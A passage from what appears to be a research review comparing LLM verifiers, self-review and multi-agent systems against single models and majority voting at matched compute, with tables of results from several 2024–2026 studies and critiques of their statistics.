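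Better prompts may reduce the difference between small and frontier verifiers. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models at judging proofs, but up to 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly. The researchers used a language model to search for prompts that addressed the small models' mistakes. A combination of these prompts raised accuracy by up to 9.1% and brought Qwen3.5-35B level with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that the small models already had much of the mathematical ability they needed.

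## Experiments in which the checker sends answers back

When a system sends rejected answers back for revision, the generator receives the verifier's criticism as input, which can make the revised answer better or worse.

On one problem in Tanveer's olympiad experiment, the generator correctly answered 17. The verifier, which was the same model, returned the objection that 17 sets of three points might give fewer than 17 distinct circles, because the nine-point circle passes through nine special points of a triangle. The generator then changed its answer to 7.

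In that case the verifier rejected a correct answer. A verifier can also accept a wrong answer, and then the generator does not revise it. After a rejection, the generator may ignore the critique, which leaves the error in place if the critique was valid but does no harm if it was mistaken. The generator may also replace one wrong answer with another, called a miscorrection, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Accuracy falls only when the generator replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

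### One generator and three verifiers

Besides self-review and review by gpt-oss-20b, Tanveer tested review by Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. All three reviewers judged the same 100 solutions by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The problems came from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems, and had numerical answers, so a program could grade the answers by exact match.

| Verifier | Final accuracy | Answers rejected | Tokens per problem |
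|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | none | 668 |
| The generator itself | 58% | 59 | 2,207 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64% | 28 | 3,511 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 2 | 1,353 |

With gpt-oss-20b, 12 answers went from wrong to right and none went from right to wrong, so the gain is very unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.0005). The gain from self-review could be chance (*p* = 0.146), and so could the difference between 58% and 64% (*p* = 0.238). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the outside verifier improved accuracy more than self-review did.

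Using Llama-3.1-8B as the checker doubled the number of tokens used and changed no answers. Llama accepted 98 solutions and rejected two, and the generator did not change its answer after either rejection. On one problem, the generator answered 6 when the correct answer was 133, and Llama restated the faulty argument and marked it correct.

### What happened after each rejection

| Outcome | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
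|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong answer changed to another wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong answer left unchanged | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Correct answer made wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answer left unchanged | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| All rejections | 59 | 28 | 2 |

Self-review rejected 18 correct answers, but the table shows only three lost because the generator kept the other 15. If it had changed those too, and also made them wrong, final accuracy would have been 43%. A more compliant generator would presumably also have acted on the nine valid rejections that this one ignored, but even repairing all nine answers would only have returned accuracy to 52%, the same as with no verifier.

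The break-even formula for revision can also be applied to these counts. Self-review led the generator to repair 9 of its 48 wrong answers (18.8%) and to damage 3 of its 52 correct ones (5.8%). The repair rate is 3.25 times the damage rate, so at these rates self-review helps a generator that is right less than about 76% of the time. If the generator complied with every false rejection, it would damage 34.6% of its correct answers, and the break-even accuracy would drop to about 35%.

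The formula sets no upper limit for gpt-oss-20b, which damaged none of the 52 correct answers in the sample. A sample that small is also consistent with a true damage rate of up to 5.6%, and at 5.6% the break-even accuracy would be about 82%.

Rejections by gpt-oss-20b led to a repair 43% of the time, compared with 15% for self-review. Tanveer concludes that the verifiers differed mainly in which answers they rejected and whether the generator acted on their critiques, and much less in the quality of the revisions. The paper supports this with similar miscorrection rates, 39% and 43%, but those are shares of all rejections. Of the wrong answers that the generator changed, 72% stayed wrong after self-review and 50% after review by gpt-oss-20b. The samples are too small to establish either that this difference is real or that the revisions were equally good.

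The study has one author and tests one generator, one prompt template and one round of revision. The verifiers saw only the ends of long solutions. Unreadable reviews from gpt-oss-20b counted as acceptances, so with readable reviews it might have caught more errors and rejected more correct answers. Tanveer attributes the results to the verifier's capability but doesn't report how many of the problems gpt-oss-20b can solve alone. The advantage of gpt-oss-20b could come from greater ability, different training, or both.

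### Equal test scores, different effects

One verifier may help and another do harm even when both solve equally many problems on their own. Bui and Mai (2026) examined this in *Who Should Verify?* using 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The model Haiku-5-5 answered each question with a short justification. A second model read both and gave its own answer, which replaced the original without going back to the first model. The first model therefore could not reject a mistaken correction.

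| | Haiku-4-5 as verifier | GPT-5.4-mini as verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when answering alone | 803 | 803 |
| Original errors repaired | 98 | 93 |
| Correct originals made wrong | 122 | 66 |
| Correct at the end | 762 | 813 |
| Break-even accuracy | 75% | 84% |

The original answers were correct on 786 questions, or 78.6%. This is above the break-even accuracy for Haiku-4-5 and below that for GPT-5.4-mini, so verification by Haiku-4-5 reduced the number of correct answers and verification by GPT-5.4-mini increased it. Both verifiers corrected nearly the same number of errors. Haiku-4-5 also did worse after reading the original answers than it did alone. The sample over-represents questions on which models disagree, so the effects may be smaller on ordinary questions.

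### Revisions that stay wrong

Tanveer cites *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) for the finding that 53 to 94% of revisions are wrong after a verifier flags an error, but the paper's experiments had no separate verifier. Either a model reviewed its own answer, or three copies of a model debated for five rounds. The researchers counted every changed answer as a "detection", even if the model had not identified an error.

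The 53 to 94% range covers 14 combinations of model, test and method. Five of them show how loosely the figure is related to accuracy:

| Model and test | Method | Answers changed | Changed answers that were wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Debate | 11.9% | 94% | −9.0 points |
| GPT-4.1, AIME | Debate | 21.0% | 84% | +8.5 points |
| GPT-4.1, harder MATH problems | Debate | 9.2% | 79% | −1.0 point |
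| GPT-4.1, GPQA | Debate | 8.4% | 67% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-4.1, GPQA | Self-correction | 21.7% | 66% | −2.0 points |

GPT-4.1 gained 8.5 points on AIME, although 84% of its changed answers were wrong. Most of the gain came in the first round of debate, and Nilayam and colleagues suggest this gain resembles the effect of a majority vote.

They also argue that extra rounds can't raise expected accuracy as long as most revisions are wrong. This doesn't follow, because changing one wrong answer to another doesn't lower accuracy. Revision raises accuracy whenever more answers go from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

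That balance is hard to check because they count damaged answers together with miscorrections. They report that damage made up under 2% of all changes, but self-correction lowered Llama's accuracy by 10 points. Replacing wrong answers with other wrong answers can't lower accuracy, and unreadable outputs, which they kept below 6%, are too few to explain the whole drop. Damage must therefore have been more common than they report, at least for Llama.

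Models can be good at choosing which answers to revise and still gain almost no accuracy. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models answering a set of multiple-choice questions were roughly 3 to 21 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a correct one, yet the net gain was close to zero. A model with 75% accuracy has three correct answers for every wrong one, so at a ratio of 3 it changes as many correct answers as wrong ones. That is not enough for a net gain, because every change to a correct answer makes it wrong and only some changes to wrong answers fix them.

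### Critiques that the generator ignores

*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens to valid criticism on 4,181 Omni-MATH problems. Every role used gpt-oss-120b, so the verifier and generator had the same weights but different instructions. In one system, a planner broke the problem down, an executor answered it, and a reviewer approved the answer or sent it back. In another, three copies of the model discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it before submission.

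An evaluator that knew the correct answer marked each submission, and the system could try again if it had failed. Final accuracy therefore includes help from an answer key, so accuracy on the first submission better measures what the reviewing contributed.

| System | First submission | After retries | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,385 |
| One agent with retries | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,123 |
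| Planner, executor and reviewer | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,351 |
| Discussion among three | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,499 |

Both multi-role systems did much better than the single agent, though they used 8 and 13 times as many tokens. The pipeline did worse than the discussion even though its reviewer was more reliable. In the pipeline, 86.1% of warnings pointed to a real error, compared with 64.4% in the discussion. Yang and colleagues call this share reviewer precision, although it concerns rejected answers rather than accepted ones.

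The pipeline changed its answer after 33.6% of valid warnings, and the discussion after 93.5%. In one case the reviewer wrote out a corrected answer, but the pipeline submitted the old one. The next answer was correct after 5.1% of valid warnings in the pipeline and 28.6% in the discussion. Ignored warnings explain only part of this gap, because even when the answer changed, the new one was right about 15% of the time in the pipeline and 31% in the discussion.

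Ignoring critiques also helped when the reviewer objected to a correct answer. The pipeline kept the correct answer in 92% of these cases, compared with 71% for the discussion.

The researchers tried two ways of making the executor respond to criticism. When they required it to acknowledge each critique, it changed its answer after only 17.5% of valid warnings, and final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The executor could satisfy this requirement by mentioning the critique and keeping its answer. When they instead placed the critique directly in the executor's working context, final accuracy rose to 86.3%. But the executor acted on only 22.7% of valid warnings, fewer than in the original pipeline, so greater responsiveness can't explain the improvement.

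In a smaller experiment with Gemma 3 27B on 835 problems, the ranking reversed. The pipeline finished at 65.6%, a single agent with retries at 60.5%, and the discussion at 58.7%. The discussion did worse even though it again acted on far more of the valid warnings than the pipeline did, 74.2% compared with 9.2%. On first submissions, it also scored below a single attempt, 38.3% compared with 42.6%. A weaker model may lose more by following bad advice than it gains by following good advice.

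It isn't clear why generators ignore valid criticism. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found the same resistance to outside feedback and ruled out several explanations, including the model's confidence and its familiarity with the data. Changes to the sampling method helped only modestly.

### Training a verifier to write useful critiques

Motwani, Smith and colleagues (2024) had an early success with *MALT*, in which they trained three copies of Llama-3.1-8B as a generator, a verifier and a refiner. The verifier and generator had different weights and instructions. The verifier criticized every answer without accepting or rejecting it, and the refiner then wrote the final answer.

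For each training question, the generator wrote three answers, the verifier wrote three critiques of each answer, and the refiner wrote three final answers from each critique, making 27 in all. A critique counted as good if at least two of its three final answers matched the answer key. Training therefore favoured critiques that the refiner could use, which addresses the problem that Yang and colleagues later measured.

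Motwani and colleagues ran each system three times per question and took a majority vote:

| System | MATH | Commonsense | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained model | 52.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Three untrained roles | 53.5% | 79.0% | 87.0% |
| Trained generator alone | 54.0% | 78.8% | 84.8% |
| Trained generator and refiner | 54.8% | 76.3% | 84.8% |
| Trained generator, verifier and refiner | 57.3% | 81.5% | 90.5% |

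Adding the trained verifier to the other two roles raised accuracy by 2.5 to 5.8 points. With an untrained verifier in the same position, the system scored within about a point of the one with no verifier. The results came from four runs on random subsets of each test, and the full system's scores typically varied by about two points between runs, so the smallest gain is uncertain. The gain also depended on voting. Without it, the trained system scored 52.3% on MATH, compared with 51.8% for a system with three untrained roles.

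In *Guided Verifier*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the verifier comment after each step of a solution to a problem with images. They fine-tuned a copy of an 8-billion-parameter model as the verifier, then trained the solver by reinforcement learning while the verifier guided it. Accuracy on MathVerse, a set of problems with diagrams, rose from 46.8% to 51.1%. This gain combines the effects of the verifier's guidance and the solver's additional training.

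Their theoretical argument for step-by-step checking depends heavily on the revision stage. They calculate that if the solver errs with probability *ε* at each step and the verifier misses a share *δ* of errors, the chance of a flawless *T*-step solution rises from (1 − *ε*)^*T* to (1 − *εδ*)^*T*. With a 5% error rate, a verifier that misses 40% of errors, and ten steps, the chance would rise from 60% to 82%. The calculation assumes that the verifier almost never rejects a correct step and that the solver fixes every error the verifier catches. Neither assumption was close to true in Tanveer's self-review condition.

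### Olympiad proofs with one model in both roles

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used the same weights for generator and verifier, with different instructions and no special training. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Each model wrote a proof and then had a fresh reasoning budget to improve it. In a separate call, the same model acted as a strict grader and had to list every problem in the proof without trying to fix any. It also had to distinguish critical errors, which break the argument, from steps that only need more justification.

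The design reduces the harm from mistaken objections. An optional extra call reviews the list of objections and deletes the wrong ones. The generator can also reject an objection, in which case its instructions encourage it to reword the proof to prevent the misunderstanding.

The system accepts a proof only if it passes five separate checks, to guard against missed errors. If a verifier accepted 90% of correct proofs and 30% of wrong ones, and its mistakes on repeated checks were independent, 59% of correct proofs and 0.2% of wrong ones would pass all five. The real false acceptance rate is probably well above 0.2%, because a model tends to miss the same flaw repeatedly. A system can tolerate rejecting many correct proofs if it can keep revising or start again.

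With each of the three models, the pipeline solved five of the six problems. When the models chose the best of 32 of their own solutions, they scored between 21.4% and 38.1% in an independent evaluation by MathArena, which tests models on mathematics competitions. The comparison doesn't isolate the verifier's contribution, because the pipeline also had different prompts, extra reasoning and repeated attempts. Gemini first solved two of the problems with hints, such as a suggestion to try induction, but later solved both without hints, using more computation.

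Huang and Yang observed that the verifier rarely missed critical errors and sometimes flagged nearly trivial steps as needing justification, but they did not measure its error rates. MathArena later ran their published code on a university competition held after the code's release. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the pipeline and 57.7% without it. This is stronger evidence for the pipeline as a whole, because other people ran the test on new problems.

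*DeepSeekMath-V2* also used one set of weights to generate and verify proofs at test time, but only after extensive special training. Before that training, when the generator wrote and assessed a proof in the same response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws.

The developers trained that verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. If rewarded only for predicting the score, it could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. They therefore trained another model to check whether the reported faults were real, and included its judgment in the reward. The average quality of the critiques, as rated by this model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, and the verifier predicted scores as accurately as before. They then trained the generator with rewards for good proofs and for accurate assessments of its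 own proofs.

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the most promising proofs using the critiques, preferring those that had found faults. It repeated this process until a proof passed all 64 checks, up to a limit of 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the best proofs and judged that the model had completely solved five of the six olympiad problems from 2025. On the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, the model scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

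These systems show that a verifier with the generator's weights can work well on difficult proofs, but not that revision is necessary. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a system called Nomos achieved top results on the 2025 Putnam by generating proofs in parallel, scoring them and consolidating the best, without revising them based on feedback.

### Why self-review was too strict here and too lenient elsewhere

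Tanveer's generator rejected 35% of its own correct answers. In Lu and colleagues' selection experiments, stronger models instead accepted too many of their own wrong answers. The two studies used different models, prompts and tasks, so the difference can't be attributed to any single factor.

The type of question may explain much of the difference. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers often solve a problem themselves and reject any answer that differs from their own. On an olympiad problem, a model that is right about half the time may well get a different answer on its second attempt, so it would reject many of its correct answers and most of its wrong ones, as Tanveer's generator did. On a factual question, a model that has learned something false will probably give the same wrong answer again and accept it. The same way of checking could therefore be too strict on olympiad problems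 and too lenient on factual questions, though none of these experiments tested this directly.

Two small studies, both by Song, also suggest that one model can be too critical or too agreeable depending on its instructions and what it reads. A model that has to look for faults may report some that aren't there. In the earlier study, a second round of review by the same model increased false alarms by 62% without finding more of the planted errors. In a pilot study, later reviewers could see the conclusions of earlier ones and simply agreed with them.

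Bui and Mai had a small Qwen model review its own answers under different instructions. The model first answered 512 multiple-choice questions about tables of forecasts and got 154 right. When told to redo the calculation, it repaired 79 wrong answers and spoiled 65 correct ones. When told to check the definition of the requested statistic, it repaired 49 and spoiled 35. The first prompt led to more changes, but both left the model with 168 correct answers. With four options per question, that score is not far above guessing, so a more capable model might respond differently to the same prompts.

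## Single models and multi-agent systems at equal compute

A model called three times on a problem will often do better than one called once, even if the extra calls don't check anything. In *Are Two Minds Better Than One?*, Stănescu, Chiper and colleagues (2026) report an experiment that does not rule out this effect. They gave 30 prompts to GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Half were mathematical and logical problems, and half asked the model to check or combine factual claims.

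The same model played every role. In one arrangement, a researcher solved the problem, a verifier worked through it and listed possible errors, and an aggregator combined the two. In the other, a planner wrote a plan, a critic attempted the solution and challenged the plan, and a judge decided between them.

| Arrangement | Calls | Accuracy | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 64.9% | 222 | 3.5 |
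| Researcher, verifier and aggregator | 3 | 71.6% | 679 | 11.5 |
| Debate with a judge | 3 | 78.3% | 767 | 13.7 |

The two arrangements scored 10 points higher on average but used three to four times the tokens and time. Three separate answers from one model would have used about 666 tokens, nearly the same as the team with the researcher, but Stănescu and colleagues didn't test voting among three answers. It is also unclear whether the verifier read the researcher's work, because the paper describes the two roles as separate "openings" and the verifier's instructions were to give its own answer.

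Each call could produce at most 300 tokens, so the teams had up to 900 tokens and the single model had 300. The single model's prompt contained only the task, while the teams' researcher agent had to list its steps. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a longer chain of thought, which one model could also have written with a higher token limit.

The sample is also very small. For each of the two models, the researcher's team got two more prompts right than the single model, and debate got four more. Stănescu and colleagues recommend the researcher's team for multi-step problems and debate for fact checking, but the two tied on the multi-step problems, at 76.6%, and debate's lead on the factual prompts came from four answers out of 30.

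### What an equal comparison requires

*PACE* sets out a rule for comparing multi-agent systems with a baseline. Researchers can credit a multi-agent system with a gain only if the baseline used at least as much compute. They can rule out a gain only if the baseline does at least as well with no more compute. Compute can mean thinking tokens, all tokens, money, time, samples or tool calls. Since no experiment can equalize all of these, researchers should choose which ones to match before they see the results.

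The paper applies this to an earlier experiment by Choi and colleagues, in which five copies of a model debated for two rounds. Across 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and the debate 71.5%. A majority vote of the five first answers, taken before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate improved on a single answer but not on a simple vote.

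Even that vote used much less compute than the debate. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and each reads the others' latest messages, the debate uses as many tokens as

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate answers, where *r* is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With five agents, two rounds and an *r* of 0.5, that comes to 20 answers, so an equal-token vote would have had four times as many voters.

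### Equal thinking budgets on multi-hop questions

Tran and Kiela compared a single model with five multi-agent designs on world-knowledge questions that require linking several facts. They used FRAMES and the four-step questions in MuSiQue. They ran the comparison with Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the sequential design, a planner divided the question into steps, and each agent passed its result to the next. In the subtask design, agents worked on separate parts at the same time. In the role design, two solvers, a fact extractor, and a skeptic each received the whole question. In the debate design, two agents answered and then criticized each other's answers. In the ensemble design, several agents answered independently and a judge picked one answer. The agents in each design shared a thinking-token budget equal to the single model's.

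These are average accuracies over the four models and two datasets:

| Budget | One model | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
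| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The single model had the highest average at every budget except 100 tokens. Its lead over the best multi-agent design was 3 points at 1,000 tokens and 0.3 points at 10,000. With newer models, the sequential design also scored nearly as high as the single model. With unlimited thinking on MuSiQue, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.1% alone and 48.9% in the sequential design.

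Between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, the single model hardly improved, while the ensemble gained almost 9 points. Anchan and Sen use a theoretical model to suggest why parallel attempts could eventually overtake longer thinking. One model's error rate may level off however long it thinks. Parallel attempts also can't reduce the error rate below a certain level, because the same misunderstanding can spoil all of them. In the simplest version of the theory, that level is *ρε*, where *ε* is the probability that one attempt fails and *ρ* is the correlation between failures.

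If an attempt fails 30% of the time and the correlation between attempts is 0.4, adding parallel attempts can't bring the failure rate below 12%. If longer thinking levels off at a 15% failure rate, enough parallel attempts will do better, provided the system can recognize a correct answer among them. Tran and Kiela didn't test budgets above 10,000 tokens, so we don't know whether their ensemble would have overtaken the single model at larger budgets.

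### Where the budgets were unequal

Tran and Kiela set the 100-token results aside because 100 tokens are too few for any of the systems to reason usefully. But most of the multi-agent advantage at that budget came from the two Gemini models, on which they couldn't enforce the limit. Debate beat the single model by about 2 points on average with Qwen and DeepSeek, and by about 14 points with Gemini.

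Google's documentation describes Gemini's thinking budget as a guide rather than a strict cap. When Tran and Kiela requested 100 thinking tokens from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the service reported 84 for the single model and more than 300 for the debate. The reported counts are also hard to interpret. With a requested budget of 10,000 on MuSiQue, the service reported 1,687 thinking tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash but returned only about 359 tokens of thinking text. The text was almost as long with a requested budget of 1,000. Tran and Kiela therefore matched the requested budgets, the only quantity they could control.

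The single model was also tested with a prompt to consider several interpretations of the question before answering. This prompt improved Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on MuSiQue at every budget, but usually lowered Qwen's. Stopping too early may therefore explain some of Gemini's apparent disadvantage as a single model.

At high budgets, token use was also unequal because a model could stop before reaching the limit. With 10,000 tokens available on MuSiQue, Qwen used 1,462 on its own and scored 27.1%. The debate used 4,465 and scored 24.4%, and the ensemble used 6,230 and scored 24.5%. By the rule in *PACE*, this strengthens the case against those two designs, since the single model scored higher with fewer tokens.

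The best result for debate is less convincing because debate appears to have used more compute. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a budget of 5,000 tokens on MuSiQue, debate scored 47.0% and the single model 41.9%, but the service reported three times as many thinking tokens for debate. A prompt asking for longer thinking raised the single model's score to 45.5%.

Small differences between the systems are also uncertain because some of the reported confidence intervals don't contain the score they describe. For example, debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 45.8% on MuSiQue at 10,000 tokens, but its reported interval is 46.1 to 47.7%. Tran and Kiela use these intervals to identify ties, treating systems as tied when their intervals overlap.

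### When corrupted reasoning reversed the result

In Tran and Kiela's theory, a multi-agent system can outperform a single model if the single model's context is degraded. They therefore corrupted Qwen's thinking text on MuSiQue before it wrote an answer, but left the question intact.

With uncorrupted thinking text, the single model scored 26.0% and the sequential design 22.9%. When random tokens replaced 30% of the text, the single model still led, 24.3% to 21.7%. At 70% replacement, the sequential design led, 22.5% to 20.0%. It also led, but only by about a point, when a mask symbol replaced 70% of the words. The single model stayed ahead when the researchers deleted 70% of the words or inserted 30 irrelevant sentences.

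The sequential design's score barely changed as the random replacements increased, possibly because each agent wrote an intact message after its corrupted thinking, so the next agent received readable text. But real reasoning seldom contains random words, and Anchan and Sen's ledger experiment is a more natural test of what happens as a context fills up.

### How close these designs come to a verifier

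None of the five designs is a plain generator and verifier. The skeptic received only the question, so it could warn of likely mistakes but could not check the solvers' work. The ensemble's judge chose among candidate answers but saw no reasoning, because each agent had instructions to return only its final answer.

The debate comes closest to checking followed by revision, because each critic had to find flaws in the other agent's answer and improve it. But the critic's published template contains only that answer, so unless the code supplied the question in some other way, the critic had to do this without knowing the question.

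All the agents in each system were copies of one model. The experiments are good evidence that dividing a fixed amount of compute among copies rarely helps on these questions, but weaker evidence about a verifier that has different training and reads the full solution.

The errors suggest that a good selector could have improved accuracy by choosing between the single model's answers and the sequential design's. At 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 389 of 1,175 questions correctly on its own, and the sequential design was right on 72 of the questions it missed. A perfect selector with access to both answers would have raised accuracy from 33.1% to 39.2%, at twice the token budget. In 23 of the 124 cases where only the single model was right, the correct answer appeared in the sequential design's thinking but not in its final answer.

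### More solutions or more checks

In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether verification is a good use of a limited compute budget. They compared self-consistency with best-of-*N* selection by a reasoning verifier that averaged the scores from several written checks of each solution.

If a check is *λ* times as long as a solution, then *S* solutions with *V* checks each cost as much as

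*S*(1 + *λV*)

unchecked solutions. For their fine-tuned verifiers, Singhi and colleagues set *λ* to 2. With 32 checks, one solution then costs as much as 65 unchecked ones, and four checked solutions cost as much as a vote of 260.

Earlier comparisons, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, counted only the solutions. By that measure, verification looked efficient here too, since Llama-3.1-8B with a verifier matched the vote's accuracy with a quarter as many solutions. When the researchers also counted the verifier's checks, verification needed eight times as much compute as the vote to reach the same accuracy.

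| Model and test | Verifier | Compute needed to match the vote | Gain over the best vote | Compute needed for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Fine-tuned | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | Fine-tuned | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | Prompted | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | Prompted | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | Fine-tuned | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |

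A verifier outperforms voting at large budgets because voting stops improving. On MATH, voting accuracy levelled off at around 128 solutions. Sampling more solutions makes it more certain which answer is most common, but that doesn't help when the most common answer is wrong. A verifier can still pick a correct answer that only a few solutions reached. This matters most on hard problems. On the hardest level of MATH, verification solved up to 30% more problems than voting.

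The reasoning model QwQ-32B followed the same pattern, although such models already check some of their own work. Verification also helped Llama-3.3-70B on GPQA's science questions, but a 2.5% gain required 256 times as much compute as the vote.

The small gains are uncertain because the researchers tested only 128 MATH problems and 64 GPQA questions. A gain of 3.8 points on MATH is about five problems. Their compute estimate also leaves out the verifier's reading of each solution, so it slightly understates the compute that verification uses.

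Fine-tuning the verifier improved its checks, and it then needed up to 16 times less compute than a prompted verifier to reach the same accuracy. But GPT-4o wrote the training examples with access to the correct solutions, so fine-tuning also gave the verifier knowledge from a stronger model and an answer key. The generator and verifier started from the same model in every test. A verifier from another model family might reach the crossover sooner, because it would probably share fewer of the generator's errors.

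For systems that use a verifier, Singhi and colleagues estimated how to divide a growing compute budget between generating solutions and checking them. The best number of solutions grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution to compute raised to the power 0.39. With ten times the compute, a system should therefore generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each.

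### Multi-agent systems that models design

Some developers let a language model design the multi-agent system, including its roles and how it combines results. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, compared six such frameworks with a majority vote of five chains of thought. They used GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro on science questions, difficult mathematics, software repairs and web research.

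The vote was usually more accurate, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The frameworks' cost includes searching for a good design and testing it, so a developer who reused one design many times would pay less per question. The clear exception to the vote's higher accuracy was the mathematics in Humanity's Last Exam, where the frameworks did better with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that a model must already be strong to benefit from complicated coordination.

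Several of the frameworks can include debate or checking. MAS-Zero, for example, generates candidate answers with different designs and uses a verifier to select the final one. The researchers examined the generated systems and found that different roles often did the same work and that many systems amounted to self-consistency in practice. Such a system is unlikely to beat self-consistency, and it also uses compute for coordination.

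The size of the loss depended on the baseline. According to *PACE*, the frameworks scored an average of 0.7 points below a single chain of thought and 4.1 points below the five-sample vote. In the nine studies that *PACE* audited, a multi-agent system beat a single answer in 123 comparisons where the researchers had also tested repeated sampling. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the system was compared with repeated sampling instead. The audit includes both this study and Tran and Kiela's, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

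Jwalapuram and colleagues also built a task that should suit several agents. Each of its 588 test problems lists investors' trades and 30 days of share prices for several companies. The system has to work out when each investor could have reached a target profit or loss, then name the one who did so first or last. The automated frameworks still did no better than the vote.

A system that the researchers designed by hand did much better. One model turned the question into a structured plan, other models looked up the prices and did the calculations for each investor separately, and ordinary Python code directed the work and compared the results. Anchan and Sen report that this system raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. It gave GPT-4o no such advantage, and Jwalapuram and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's weaker reasoning.

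The handmade system didn't rely on a verifier. Its agents worked from short extracts instead of the full price tables, and the code made the final comparison without error. Either change could account for much of the improvement, and a developer could give a single model the same code.

### Agent tasks that suit several agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison on agent tasks. It covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and architecture, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

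Besides the single agent, they tested four architectures. Independent agents worked separately, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. With central coordination, an orchestrator assigned the work, checked the results and combined them. In the decentralized version, agents debated until they reached a consensus. A hybrid added some direct exchange between agents to the orchestrator. The success rates for three of the five show how much the effect depends on the task:

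| Benchmark | One agent | Central coordination | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 32% | about 21% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | about 56% |

Kim and colleagues report these effects as relative changes, which range from a gain of 80.8% on financial analysis to a loss of 70.0% on planning. In absolute terms, the gain is 28 percentage points and the loss is 40. The average change over all benchmarks and multi-agent architectures was −0.3%.

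The records of individual runs help explain the two extremes. On a financial question, one agent could study news and regulation while a second read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these searches one after another and covered less material. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks and crafted the item. The central system assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting needed to be done separately. The agents then used much of their budget on messages.

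Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of the tasks. The software and planning results fit this estimate. The office results fit it less well, because debate raised success from 62.9% to 66.4%. On command-line tasks, central coordination did worse than a single agent that succeeded only about a third of the time, so a low single-agent score doesn't guarantee that extra agents will help.

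The 45% threshold is also imprecise. It comes from dividing one regression coefficient, 0.040, by another, 0.236. The 95% interval for the first runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%. Extra agents tended to help less when the single agent was already strong, but this tendency was statistically significant only in the basic analysis and merely suggestive after correction for multiple tests.

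In cross-validation, the regression explained only 37.3% of the variation in success. A much simpler version, using just the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36.0%. The full regression correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of held-out combinations, but these came from the same six benchmarks used to fit it. Its predictions of success rates were much less reliable for a benchmark that was not used in the fitting.

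### Coordination costs and error amplification

Kim and colleagues gave all systems the same maximum number of iterations in total, and they describe the token budgets as equal. Their efficiency figures suggest otherwise:

| | One agent | Independent | Debate | Central | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
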